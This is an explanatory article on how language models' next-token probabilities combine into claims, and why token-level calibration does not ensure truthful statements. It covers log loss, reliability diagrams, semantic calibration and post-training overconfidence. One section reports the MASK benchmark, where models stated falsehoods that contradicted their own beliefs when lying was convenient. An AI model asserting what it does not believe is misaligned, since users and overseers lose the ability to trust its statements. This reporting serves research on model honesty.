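# Why locally probable tokens can add up to false claims

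## How a language model turns token probabilities into statements

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large neural networks that write text one small piece at a time. Each piece, called a token, can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. For instance, the name DEEPSEEK may be split into the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K.

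Developers train these networks to give good probabilities for the next token, but readers want true statements, and a text can be false even when each token in it was likely. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chat models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). One gave a title from Carnegie Mellon in 2002, another a different title from Harvard in 2005, and the third yet another from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong, though each answer would pass for a real entry in a library catalogue.

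### From the next token to a whole string

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-token prediction with the opening words "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A real distribution covers the model's entire vocabulary and gives most tokens a probability near zero. To produce it, the network first gives each token a raw score, called a logit. It then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total of the results, which yields positive numbers that sum to one.

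To get from single tokens to a whole string, one multiplies. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of methods for generating text, define a language model by this product, which is the chain rule of probability. For a prompt x and a continuation of n tokens,

p(y₁y₂…yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁),

where the vertical bar means "given". Every factor is conditional on all the tokens before it. In the textbook's example, once "all" is in place the probability of "the" is 0.77. Suppose that "fish" then gets 0.90 and the full stop 0.80. The continuation "all the fish." has probability 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.24.

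The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. A hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each give a product of about 0.00003. An accurate encyclopedia article has a far lower probability than that because it could have been written in so many other ways, so a low string probability does not indicate that a text is false.

To produce text by sampling, the software draws one token at random according to the network's probability distribution, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. Over many runs from the same prompt, each string appears about as often as the chain rule predicts. Two common settings change these frequencies. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, and temperature sharpens or flattens each distribution before the draw. From the second step on, the network conditions on its own output as well as the prompt. Given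 a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model puts a high probability on "Charles" and then, once "Charles" has been added, on "Darwin". The statement is whatever the chosen tokens mean together, and the program never picks a fact from a list.

### What training fits

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which developers run the network over a vast body of existing text. At each position, they compute the log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

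Logarithms turn products into sums. The four tokens of "all the fish." have losses of 0.82, 0.26, 0.11 and 0.22, which add up to 1.41, or minus the logarithm of 0.24, the probability of the whole string. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, writes the loss in two equal ways, once for the full text and once as a sum over its tokens. Lowering the total token loss on a document is therefore the same as raising the probability of that document, so training on tokens does not neglect a separate document-level goal.

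A small case shows where the loss reaches its minimum. Suppose that after a certain opening, real texts continue with "rain" 70% of the time and with "snow" 30% of the time. A model that gives "rain" 0.9 pays 0.76 on average; one that gives it 0.5 pays 0.69; one that gives it 0.7 pays 0.61, and no other value does better. The same holds for whole texts. If p is the distribution the texts come from and q the model's, then

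average log loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first term, the entropy of p, measures how unpredictable the texts are in themselves, and no model can reduce it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that models produce false output because they write word by word, and that a program that composed whole sentences at once would be safer. Any distribution over complete texts, however it arose, can be rewritten as a series of next-token distributions, and human speakers also produce one word at a time. They acknowledge that this argument sets computation aside, so it does not address what a network of limited size can work out before it must commit to the next token. But the argument is right about the target of training, which is the distribution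 of text.

A language model's training reflects the truth only as far as the text does. If nine in ten passages that mention a broken mirror continue with seven years of bad luck, the model minimises its loss by giving that continuation a probability of nine in ten. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) cites this superstition as an example of the common misconceptions that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would repeat.

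Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, then apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when they earn a reward, for instance from human raters. Chat products all use post-trained models. In a base model, a probability of 0.7 for a token is an estimate of how often similar text continues with that token. After reinforcement learning, the probability also reflects what earned reward, so the argument from log loss no longer applies directly.

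### Calibration and how to read it

Calibration is a testable definition of good probabilities. The statistician Dawid illustrated it with a weather forecaster in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and if forecasts at every other level match outcomes in the same way. Because calibration compares a collection of forecasts with a collection of outcomes, it doesn't require any particular day to have a "true" probability of rain, an idea Dawid doubted was meaningful.

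Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and how often the event occurred on the vertical axis. An analyst sorts the predictions into groups of similar probability and plots a point for each group. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Dawid's example of a poor forecaster has a point at 30% across and 20% up, below the diagonal, because it rained less often than forecast. With language models, the horizontal axis usually shows the probability of the model's preferred answer, so a point below the diagonal means overconfidence and a point above it means underconfidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) describes an overconfident model that puts 70% on its answers to a set of questions and gets 60% of them right. It also helps to check how many predictions are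 in each group, since a point based on only a dozen can be far from the diagonal by chance.

A forecast can be calibrated and still be of little use for making decisions. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a city, and one forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Another gives 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and rain occurs at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Dawid made the same point, noting that a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated. Log loss does distinguish the two forecasters, averaging 0.61 per day for the first and 0.33 for the second. Even with the second forecaster, one in ten of the 90% days is dry, as calibration requires.

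In 2023, OpenAI published the best-known reliability diagrams for a language model, a pair for GPT-4 that Kalai and colleagues reprint. They show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards. Both diagrams are based on multiple-choice questions, where the only plausible responses were A, B, C or D.

### Tokens, strings and claims

That detail limits what the plots can show. When the whole answer is the letter B, the probability of the token is the same as the probability of the string and the probability of choosing that answer. For open questions, these three probabilities differ.

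Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 25% of the time, and "The capital of France is Paris" 15% of the time, and names other cities the remaining 10%. The opening token "The" has a probability of at least 15% but conveys nothing about France. No single string has a probability above 50%, yet 90% of the answers make the same claim, which is a statement that is true or false however it is worded. Nakkiran and colleagues calculate a claim's probability by mapping every string to the answer it expresses and adding up the probabilities of the strings that express the same answer.

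We also check these probabilities against different outcomes: a token's against whether real text continues with that token, a string's against whether exactly those words appear, and a claim's against whether the claim is true. The 0.90 for Paris is, strictly, the chance that a sampled answer will assert that Paris is the capital. It may not also be a fair estimate of the chance that the assertion is correct, since a model could predict wording well and still estimate correctness badly.

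A plausible but false claim from a language model is usually called a hallucination. Another definition counts any output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. A myth copied faithfully from the web is a hallucination only under the first definition, while a lucky guess that turns out to be true is one only under the second. Kalai and colleagues, who use the first definition, point out that if the training data contained no errors, every factual error would also be ungrounded. Real training data does contain errors, so the choice of definition matters. The first is more useful to a reader deciding whether to believe a sentence.

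### Truthfulness and honesty

A system can make a false claim because it is mistaken or because it is willing to assert what it does not believe. To separate these cases, Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. They use "true" in the everyday sense, in which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. They call a system undeluded if everything it believes is true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, but an honest system that is deluded can state falsehoods it believes.

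One argument for holding AI systems to truthfulness first is that people can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for software to believe something. Another is that rewarding honesty alone leaves a loophole. If training rewards a false statement and also rewards agreement between statement and belief, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction experimentally in *The MASK Benchmark*. They treated the answer a model gave consistently to neutral questions as its belief. They then asked about the same matter in a situation that made a false answer convenient, and counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the belief. Across 27 models, the accuracy of beliefs rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before,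 and the researchers attribute the differences in honesty largely to design choices and fine-tuning, so honesty need not fall as models get larger. The results do show, however, that knowing more does not by itself make a model more honest.

MASK treats belief as all or nothing, although a model's confidence comes in degrees. If a model's answers favour one date for a treaty 60% of the time, stating that date flatly is consistent with its leading answer but hides the other 40%. Honesty here therefore has a stricter meaning, which is to assert only what one's own confidence supports and to express doubt where there is doubt. Developers have adopted a similar standard. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, directs Claude to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". Its honesty norms apply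 only to sincere assertions, so a villain's speech in a story that a user requested does not break them. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, now treats honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

A model can meet that standard only if its claims come with a usable measure of confidence, but pretraining supplies probabilities for tokens. The chain rule combines these into probabilities for strings, and adding the probabilities of all the strings that express a claim gives a probability for the claim. Both steps are mathematically exact. It is much less clear which guarantees about the calibration and accuracy of a model's next-token predictions still hold for the claims in its text.

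## What token-level calibration guarantees and what it leaves open

A tempting argument leads from good token probabilities to true statements:

- Log loss pulls a model's next-token probabilities towards the frequencies in real text.
- The probability of a string is the product of its token probabilities.
- Text mostly reports facts.
- So a statement to which a model gives a high probability is probably true.

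Only the product rule holds exactly as stated. Calibration is a weaker property than the argument needs, and its definition shows why.

### What counts as calibrated

Token-level calibration compares a model's next-token probabilities with the tokens that follow in real text. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give a strict version. Let X be a context, Y the token that actually comes next, and q_X the model's distribution over its whole vocabulary in that context. The model is fully calibrated if

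Pr(Y = y | q_X) = q_X(y) for every token y.

Across all the places in the text where the model predicts 0.7 for "rain", 0.2 for "snow" and 0.1 for "hail", token-level calibration requires "rain" to follow 70% of the time, "snow" 20% and "hail" 10%. The same must hold for every other prediction the model makes.

A network with a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens hardly ever produces exactly the same distribution twice, so nobody can check this condition directly. Researchers check weaker ones. The usual summary number, expected calibration error (ECE), looks only at the most probable token. It is the average distance of a reliability diagram's points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each group, or bin:

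ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where bin m holds n_m of the N predictions, confidence is the average top probability in the bin, and accuracy is how often the top token was the real one. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of training small models to imitate larger ones, uses this method with 21 bins and acknowledges that it ignores every token below the top one.

That omission matters for a language model because sampling can draw any token. *Full-ECE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests the whole distribution. Among tokens drawn from the model's predictions with probability q, a fraction q should match the real next token. To estimate the error, the method takes every token in the vocabulary at every position, sorts the probabilities into shared bins, and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of entries that were the real next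 token. Testing each token separately would leave too little data for many tokens. In the paper's test set of 5,000 sentences, 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared at most ten times.

Liu and colleagues also call their condition full calibration, but it is weaker than the definition above. Suppose a model gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 in contexts where rain follows 80% of the time, and gives "sun" a probability of 0.7 in equally many contexts where sun follows 60% of the time. Both sets of predictions fall in the same bin, where the errors cancel because the predicted word follows 70% of the time on average.

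### Calibrated on every token, false half the time

In a hypothetical world, all text consists of two equally common sentences, "Paris, France" and "Rome, Italy", each of which places a city in a country. A model gives Paris and Rome a probability of 0.5 each, then gives France and Italy 0.5 each, regardless of the city.

This model is calibrated even in the strict sense. Half of all sentences do begin with Paris. At the country position, the model always gives France a probability of one half, and France does appear there half the time. But sampling yields "Paris, France", "Paris, Italy", "Rome, France" and "Rome, Italy" equally often, so half of the model's sentences are false, although the text it imitates contains no false sentences.

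The model meets the definition of calibration because the definition groups contexts by the model's prediction, and the model makes the same prediction after "Paris" and "Rome" when the two need different ones. To write only true sentences here, it would have to match the frequencies after each word separately. Matching the frequencies in every context minimises log loss, and is a stronger condition than calibration.

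Log loss does expose the failure. The model pays 0.69 for the city and another 0.69 for the country, where an ideal model would pay 0.69 for the city and nothing for the country. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive the general rule. For a fully calibrated model,

average log loss = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | q_X).

The entropy H(Y | X) measures how unpredictable the next token remains given the whole context. The mutual information I(Y; X | q_X) measures how much more the context reveals about the next token once the model's prediction is known. At the country position, the entropy is zero and the mutual information is 0.69, because the city determines the country but the model ignores the city. In their own, more extreme example, a model that always predicts each token's overall frequency, regardless of what came before, is fully calibrated, but its output would be incoherent.

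Weaker calibration conditions rule out even less. The Paris and Rome model also passes the pooled test of Liu and colleagues when the test is applied to whole strings, because it gives each of four strings a probability of 0.25 and exactly one of the four occurs each time. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a model can meet the calibration condition in their theorem without any knowledge of the language, by spreading its probability evenly over all plausible strings.

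No modern network would place Paris in Italy. But when it predicts an obscure person's birthplace, it may have little information beyond how often each town appears in such sentences, which limits it in much the same way as the toy model.

### Ten likely details

Suppose that a model's conditional probabilities are all exactly right. It writes a short biography with ten details, such as the year of birth, the town and the school, and each detail has a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. On average nine of the ten details are true, so a reader who checks one at random will usually find it true, but about two in three biographies contain at least one falsehood. For 90% of such biographies to be entirely true, each detail would need about a 99% chance of being true.

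Each probability in the calculation is already conditional on the earlier details, so the details need not be independent. They may all be right or wrong together, for example when the only real doubt is which of two people with the same name the question concerns. In that case, the later probabilities rise towards one once the first detail is right, and the product stays near 0.9. The chance of an error therefore depends on the number of separate places where the text can go wrong. The better-known claim that accuracy must decay exponentially with length holds only if we also assume that the risk stays the same at every step.

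The token probabilities of a string multiply in the same way, but they depend on wording as well as fact. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small model, SmolLM2-135M. After "A computer is not an", the model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055. The resulting sentence is true, but roughly fifty other words could plausibly fill the same place. After "A computer is an", "airplane" gets 0.00003. The model makes the false version about 170 times less likely than the true one, but anyone who read the raw probabilities as chances of being true would reject both. Richardson and colleagues rescale token probabilities to account for the number of plausible alternatives before treating them as evidence of what a model supports.

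### What people write and what is so

Even a perfect model of text only predicts what people write. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses the example of a coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model of text should give "heads" a probability equal to the frequency with which people write it. A forecaster who earns a point for each correct guess should say "heads" every time. A gambler who wants to know the coin's bias needs the actual probability of heads. The frequency in text equals that probability only if writers see the tosses and faithfully report every outcome.

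Writers rarely mention things in proportion to how often they occur, so they can mislead a model without writing anything false. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. Every sentence about a green banana in the training data may be accurate, but green is still overrepresented among the banana colours that people mention. This is called reporting bias, and removing every error from the training data would not fix it.

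A model calibrated to what people say can also repeat their misconceptions. In a 2022 survey of American adults that Wagner and Abend use, about 80% held that the Earth is round, 10% that it is flat, and 10% were unsure. A model that answered in those proportions would match the population, but in one conversation out of ten it would assert that the Earth is flat without expressing doubt. Wagner and Abend would prefer a single answer that weighs the evidence and reports the disagreement. A model also gets a low loss for correctly predicting fiction, such as "Baker Street" after "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B", just as it does for predicting a real address in a biography. The model can usually infer from context which kind of text it is continuing, but log loss has no separate term for whether the text is true.

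The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an example from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs questions with "statistically appealing" false answers. GPT-4 had to give the surname of a rock singer and guitarist, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis. It chose Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins. Presley is almost certainly the more likely word after "Elvis" in ordinary text, so a model has to give the clue about the actor enough weight to overcome that.

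Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence, in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, that log loss itself can teach the right probabilities when the training text follows them. They asked 12 models for a single random number from a distribution specified in the prompt, drew 1,000 answers per prompt, and found that the answers often lay far from that distribution. They then trained the models on numbers drawn from known distributions, in one variant with ordinary next-token log loss. On types of distribution left out of the training, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. But the 12 models had already gone through post-training, so their original errors may not all have come from pretraining text.

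### How well calibration holds on running text

Log loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies, so a base model should be close to calibrated on tokens after training. To measure how much miscalibration remains in finished models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 public checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families. This lowered log loss on held-out text by less than 0.34% in every case. Nearly all of the loss that better prediction could still remove therefore lies in the mutual-information term, where a model fails to use information in the context, as the Paris and Rome model does.

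Liu and colleagues found that their error measure, Full-ECE, fell steadily during the training of Baichuan-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. They also showed that it depends little on the number of bins. When they used between 5 and 500 bins for another model of the same size, Full-ECE had a relative standard deviation of 8%, compared with 45% for a measure that tests each token separately. But they tracked Baichuan-2 with only ten bins. The lowest bin then covers every probability up to 0.1, which includes almost the whole vocabulary at almost every position. Errors in opposite directions cancel inside that bin, so a good score is weak evidence that the model is calibrated on the improbable tokens that spell out an unusual surname or date.

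All these measurements use contexts written by people, so they give no guarantee for contexts the model wrote. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested this case using entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its predictions. For a fully calibrated model, the average entropy on human text equals the log loss on that text. They compared the log loss with the entropy along passages of up to 1,024 tokens that the models had generated, for models with about half a billion to 70 billion parameters.

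The entropy increasingly exceeded the log loss as the passages grew. Large models drifted about as fast as small ones on Wikipedia articles and stories, but did better on computer code. At the typical rate measured for prose, cutting the error by a factor of ten would take ten billion times as much data. Rising entropy is a sign of growing incoherence and doesn't measure how many claims are false, but it shows that good calibration on human-written contexts may not carry over to contexts the model wrote itself.

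### Multiple choice, where one token is the whole claim

The best-known evidence that language models are calibrated comes from multiple-choice questions, which avoid most of these gaps. The prompt lists the options with their letters and ends with "Answer:". The next token is then the whole claim, so no probabilities need to be added across paraphrases or multiplied across later details. Predicting the text is also almost the same as predicting the truth, because in a quiz printed with its answers, the letter after "Answer:" is usually right.

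Calibration does not guarantee that a model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave each of four answer letters a probability of 0.25 on every question could be calibrated, just as a forecaster could be by always quoting the long-run frequency of rain.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic made the first extensive study of this format in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of question sets. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. This held even on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions. The researchers stress that the model must see the options first, because otherwise each answer's probability is split among its paraphrases.

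When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last multiple-choice option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. A model can choose among ordinary options by comparing them, but to use "none of the above" well, it has to judge whether each remaining answer is correct on its own, which is closer to what a reader of free text wants from it. They had more success when they showed the model a single answer and asked whether it was true or false, though the largest model was still overconfident at the extremes.

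A lettered format also doesn't ensure that the first token is a letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) reports that for two of Google's Gemma models, the most probable first token was never one of the valid letters. An analyst who compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D would miss this, and those probabilities might be tiny. Prefilling, which means starting the model's answer with a fixed phrase, made valid letters more common.

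### What post-training does to the picture

OpenAI's two reliability diagrams for GPT-4 show good calibration before reinforcement learning and much worse calibration after it. OpenAI made them using part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. For each question, it plotted the probabilities of all four letters, not just the model's preferred answer.

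The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also shows that the base and post-trained models were equally accurate on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so post-training seems to have changed the model's confidence but not its overall accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but post-training brought a large improvement. Post-training made the model worse calibrated on one test and more truthful on another, which suggests that calibration and truthfulness are different properties.

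GPT-4 is long out of date, but later work finds the same pattern in other models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) documents overconfidence in various post-trained versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1 models. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports it in a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback and in models trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

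Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. Wagner and Abend consider it a category error to expect a model's output probabilities to equal its chance of being right. In their view, a system rewarded for its best answer should put all its probability on that answer, as the forecaster with the biased coin does. They recommend asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, but concede that such statements are often poorly calibrated too.

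Their account explains why the error runs towards overconfidence, but the older experiments suggest that reinforcement learning does not always push all the probability onto the best guess. Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely restored calibration in their post-trained models, and the same setting worked for three different sets of questions. At that temperature, a 95-to-5 preference between two answers becomes roughly 76 to 24. If training had put all the probability on the best guess, no rescaling could have recovered the difference between a reliable answer and a doubtful one. Training had evidently exaggerated the models' confidence while leaving much of the information in it intact, although Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that changing the temperature cannot repair.

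Good calibration on multiple-choice questions is little evidence of good calibration in prose. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 on questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with similar confidence. That would be useful to a doctor choosing among four listed diagnoses, but the study could make the comparison only because the model scored each option, and it left the calibration of longer text as an open problem. A written diagnosis has no single token whose probability can be checked against its accuracy, so anyone testing semantic calibration must first decide which answers mean the same thing.

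## When calibration on meaning emerges from training on tokens

Log loss scores a model on the exact tokens that come next, not on their meaning. Even so, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple found in 2025 that a base model trained this way can give a usable probability for an answer as a whole. They sampled many answers to the same question and counted how often each meaning came up. The share of the most common meaning was close to its chance of being right. They also proposed a mechanism that would produce this match without anyone training for it, and that predicts where the match should break down.

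### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting meanings requires a rule for sorting strings. Nakkiran and colleagues call this rule a collapsing function, B. It takes a question x and an answer string z and returns one of a finite number of classes. If B puts strings together when they express the same answer, its groups are semantic classes. The probability of a class is the total probability of the strings in it:

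π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), over all strings z with B(x, z) = k.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" 50 times. It writes "Canberra" 20 times, "The capital is Canberra" 15 times, "Sydney" 10 times and "The capital is Sydney" 5 times. B groups the answers into classes by meaning, which gives 35 answers for Canberra and 15 for Sydney, or probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. The semantic confidence is the probability of the most common class, here 0.70. The semantic accuracy is 1 because that class is correct, and would be 0 if Sydney were the most common.

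A model is semantically calibrated if its leading answer is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and similarly at every other level. This definition covers only the leading answer, so it places no condition on the 0.30 for Sydney. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect the whole distribution over meanings to be calibrated, because that requirement is too demanding even to check when there are many classes.

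The definition also depends on B, since the same model could be calibrated under one grouping of answers and miscalibrated under another, so the general term is B-calibration. In the experiments on mathematics, B usually just extracts the final number. For trivia, a separate language model reduces each answer to a short form and judges whether two short forms agree, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" fall in one class. This works for questions with a single short answer. A biography with ten details has no obvious semantic class, so the results below do not extend to it directly.

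### Miscalibration as a missed saving

Suppose that on questions where a model's semantic confidence is 70%, its leading answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple adjustment would then lower its log loss. On each of these questions, multiply the probability of every string in the leading class by 9/14, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The leading class falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and everything else rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Within each class, the relative probabilities of different wordings stay the same. The average saving per question is

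0.6 × ln(0.60/0.70) + 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.30) ≈ 0.023.

Nakkiran and colleagues state this exactly in Theorem 7. A model is perfectly calibrated under B if and only if its expected log loss is not lowered by any adjustment that raises or lowers the leading class's probability by an amount depending only on the semantic confidence.

The proof uses the slope of the loss. When the probability of the leading class is raised slightly at one confidence level, the loss changes in proportion to the gap between confidence and accuracy at that level. If there is a gap, a small adjustment in one direction will reduce the loss. If there is no gap at any level, the slope is zero for every such adjustment. The loss is convex in these adjustments (it curves upwards), so a point with zero slope is a minimum, and larger adjustments can't reduce the loss either. The loss of a string is the sum of its token losses,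 so the same argument applies to a model trained only on tokens.

In the theorem, an answer is "right" if it agrees with the reference answer in the data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions compete with the correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but they used multiple-choice questions.

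### Shifting a meaning one token at a time

A network cannot multiply the probability of a meaning directly, because it outputs only next-token distributions. To lower the probability of Canberra from 0.70 to 0.60, it has to change the token probabilities at each step so that their combined effect is that reduction.

In the example, the first token is "Canberra" with probability 0.40, "Sydney" with 0.20 or "The" with 0.40. Three quarters of the answers that open with "The" end in Canberra. Let g be the chance that an answer with a given beginning will end in the leading class, and r the multiplier for that class, here 9/14. The correct adjustment multiplies each token's probability by

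1 − g + r × g

and then rescales. For "Canberra" g is 1, for "Sydney" it is 0, and for "The" it is 0.75. The new first-token probabilities are 0.34, 0.27 and 0.39. After "The capital is", the same rule lowers "Canberra" from 0.75 to 0.66. The two routes to Canberra now add up to 0.60.

Theorem 10 generalises this example. For any B and any adjustment of the kind in Theorem 7, a small circuit can compute a token's adjusted probability from its original probability, the value of g at that point in the answer, and the value of g before the first token. The hard part is therefore computing g. A network can make the adjustment easily if it can predict how its answers are distributed over meanings, both before it starts writing and as it writes.

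The network does not need to predict which answer is correct. When asked for the capital of Australia, it probably has enough information before it answers to estimate how often it will say Canberra. But when a problem takes ten lines of arithmetic, the final answer depends on working that the network hasn't yet written.

### Which steps are proved

The full argument has three steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues are explicit that they have fully proved only the last:

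- **A model that can foresee the distribution of its answers can easily learn the adjustments.** Theorem 10 proves a weaker statement, that a small circuit can represent them. Training might still fail to find that circuit.
- **Pretraining has already made any adjustment that is easy to learn and lowers the loss.** This is an assumption. It has some support from an earlier theorem about neural networks, according to which fitting a slightly larger network leaves no improvement that a small one could represent.
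- **A model that no such adjustment can improve is calibrated under B.** This is Theorem 7, and the converse holds too.

The middle assumption is fairly modest, because it requires only that a model have no easy improvements left, not that it be the best possible. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this at the level of tokens, since recalibrating finished base models hardly lowered their loss. The assumption may also explain why image classifiers are sometimes severely overconfident. Their developers care about accuracy, so they often keep training after the loss on unseen images has begun to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text closely and stop earlier.

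Theorem 7 compares a model with a single distribution of questions and answers, but in practice models are pretrained on many kinds of text. The argument therefore applies only if the test questions resemble some part of the training text closely enough for the model to behave as if it had trained on them. The model must also be able to distinguish between kinds of question, because trivia and arithmetic might need different adjustments.

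### How the researchers tested it

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA consists of questions chosen to be hard for older OpenAI models.

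Each prompt contained five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. The researchers drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and sorted them with B. They compared semantic confidence with accuracy across each dataset, using a smoothed version of expected calibration error.

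They also tested the mechanism more directly by checking whether a model can predict its own answers. They added a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights, to a base model and kept the original weights fixed. They trained the adapter to output the final answer immediately, with the same frequencies as the model's 50 sampled answers. If the model normally reasoned in steps, the adapter had to predict the result without them. The adapter's remaining error, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows how hard the model's answers are to predict. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it can predict miscalibration on ungraded questions.

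Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and all three answer styles on GSM8K, models were well calibrated when their answers were predictable and poorly calibrated otherwise. This correlation rests on only 15 points from one model family. Most of the poorly calibrated points come from chain-of-thought runs, so the correlation largely repeats what the main experiments show about reasoning. The exception is the smallest model, with half a billion parameters. Even when it answered in full sentences without reasoning, the adapter struggled to predict its answers and its calibration was poor, as the theory implies.

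### Base models, post-training and chain of thought

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. Most models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as much larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but on multiple-choice questions. Under the theory, a small model will spread its answers more widely, but it can still be calibrated as long as it can predict those answers, even if they are often wrong.

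Such a model can still produce many false statements, because a user usually sees one sampled answer rather than the most common of 50. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a semantic confidence of 70% on a set of questions. A single sample gives the leading answer 70% of the time, and that answer is right on 70% of the questions, so 49% of samples are correct leading answers. The other answers make up 30% of samples and can be right only on the 30% of questions where the leading answer is wrong, so they add at most 9%. Between 42% and 51% of the sampled answers are therefore false.

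Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. The most informative comparison is between three models, each built on the one before. The first, Mistral 7B, is a base model. The second had further training on instructions and suitable responses, using ordinary log loss, and the third added direct preference optimisation (DPO). The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO model was much worse. This is only one lineage, but it suggests that training a model to act as an assistant need not damage semantic calibration as long as the loss is still log loss.

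Chain of thought also worsened calibration on mathematics, even in base models that were well calibrated when they answered the same problems immediately. Base models became underconfident. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts and its wrong answers are spread over many different numbers. The correct answer will then almost always be the most common one in 50 samples. If this holds for most problems, semantic accuracy is close to 100% while semantic confidence is only about 60%.

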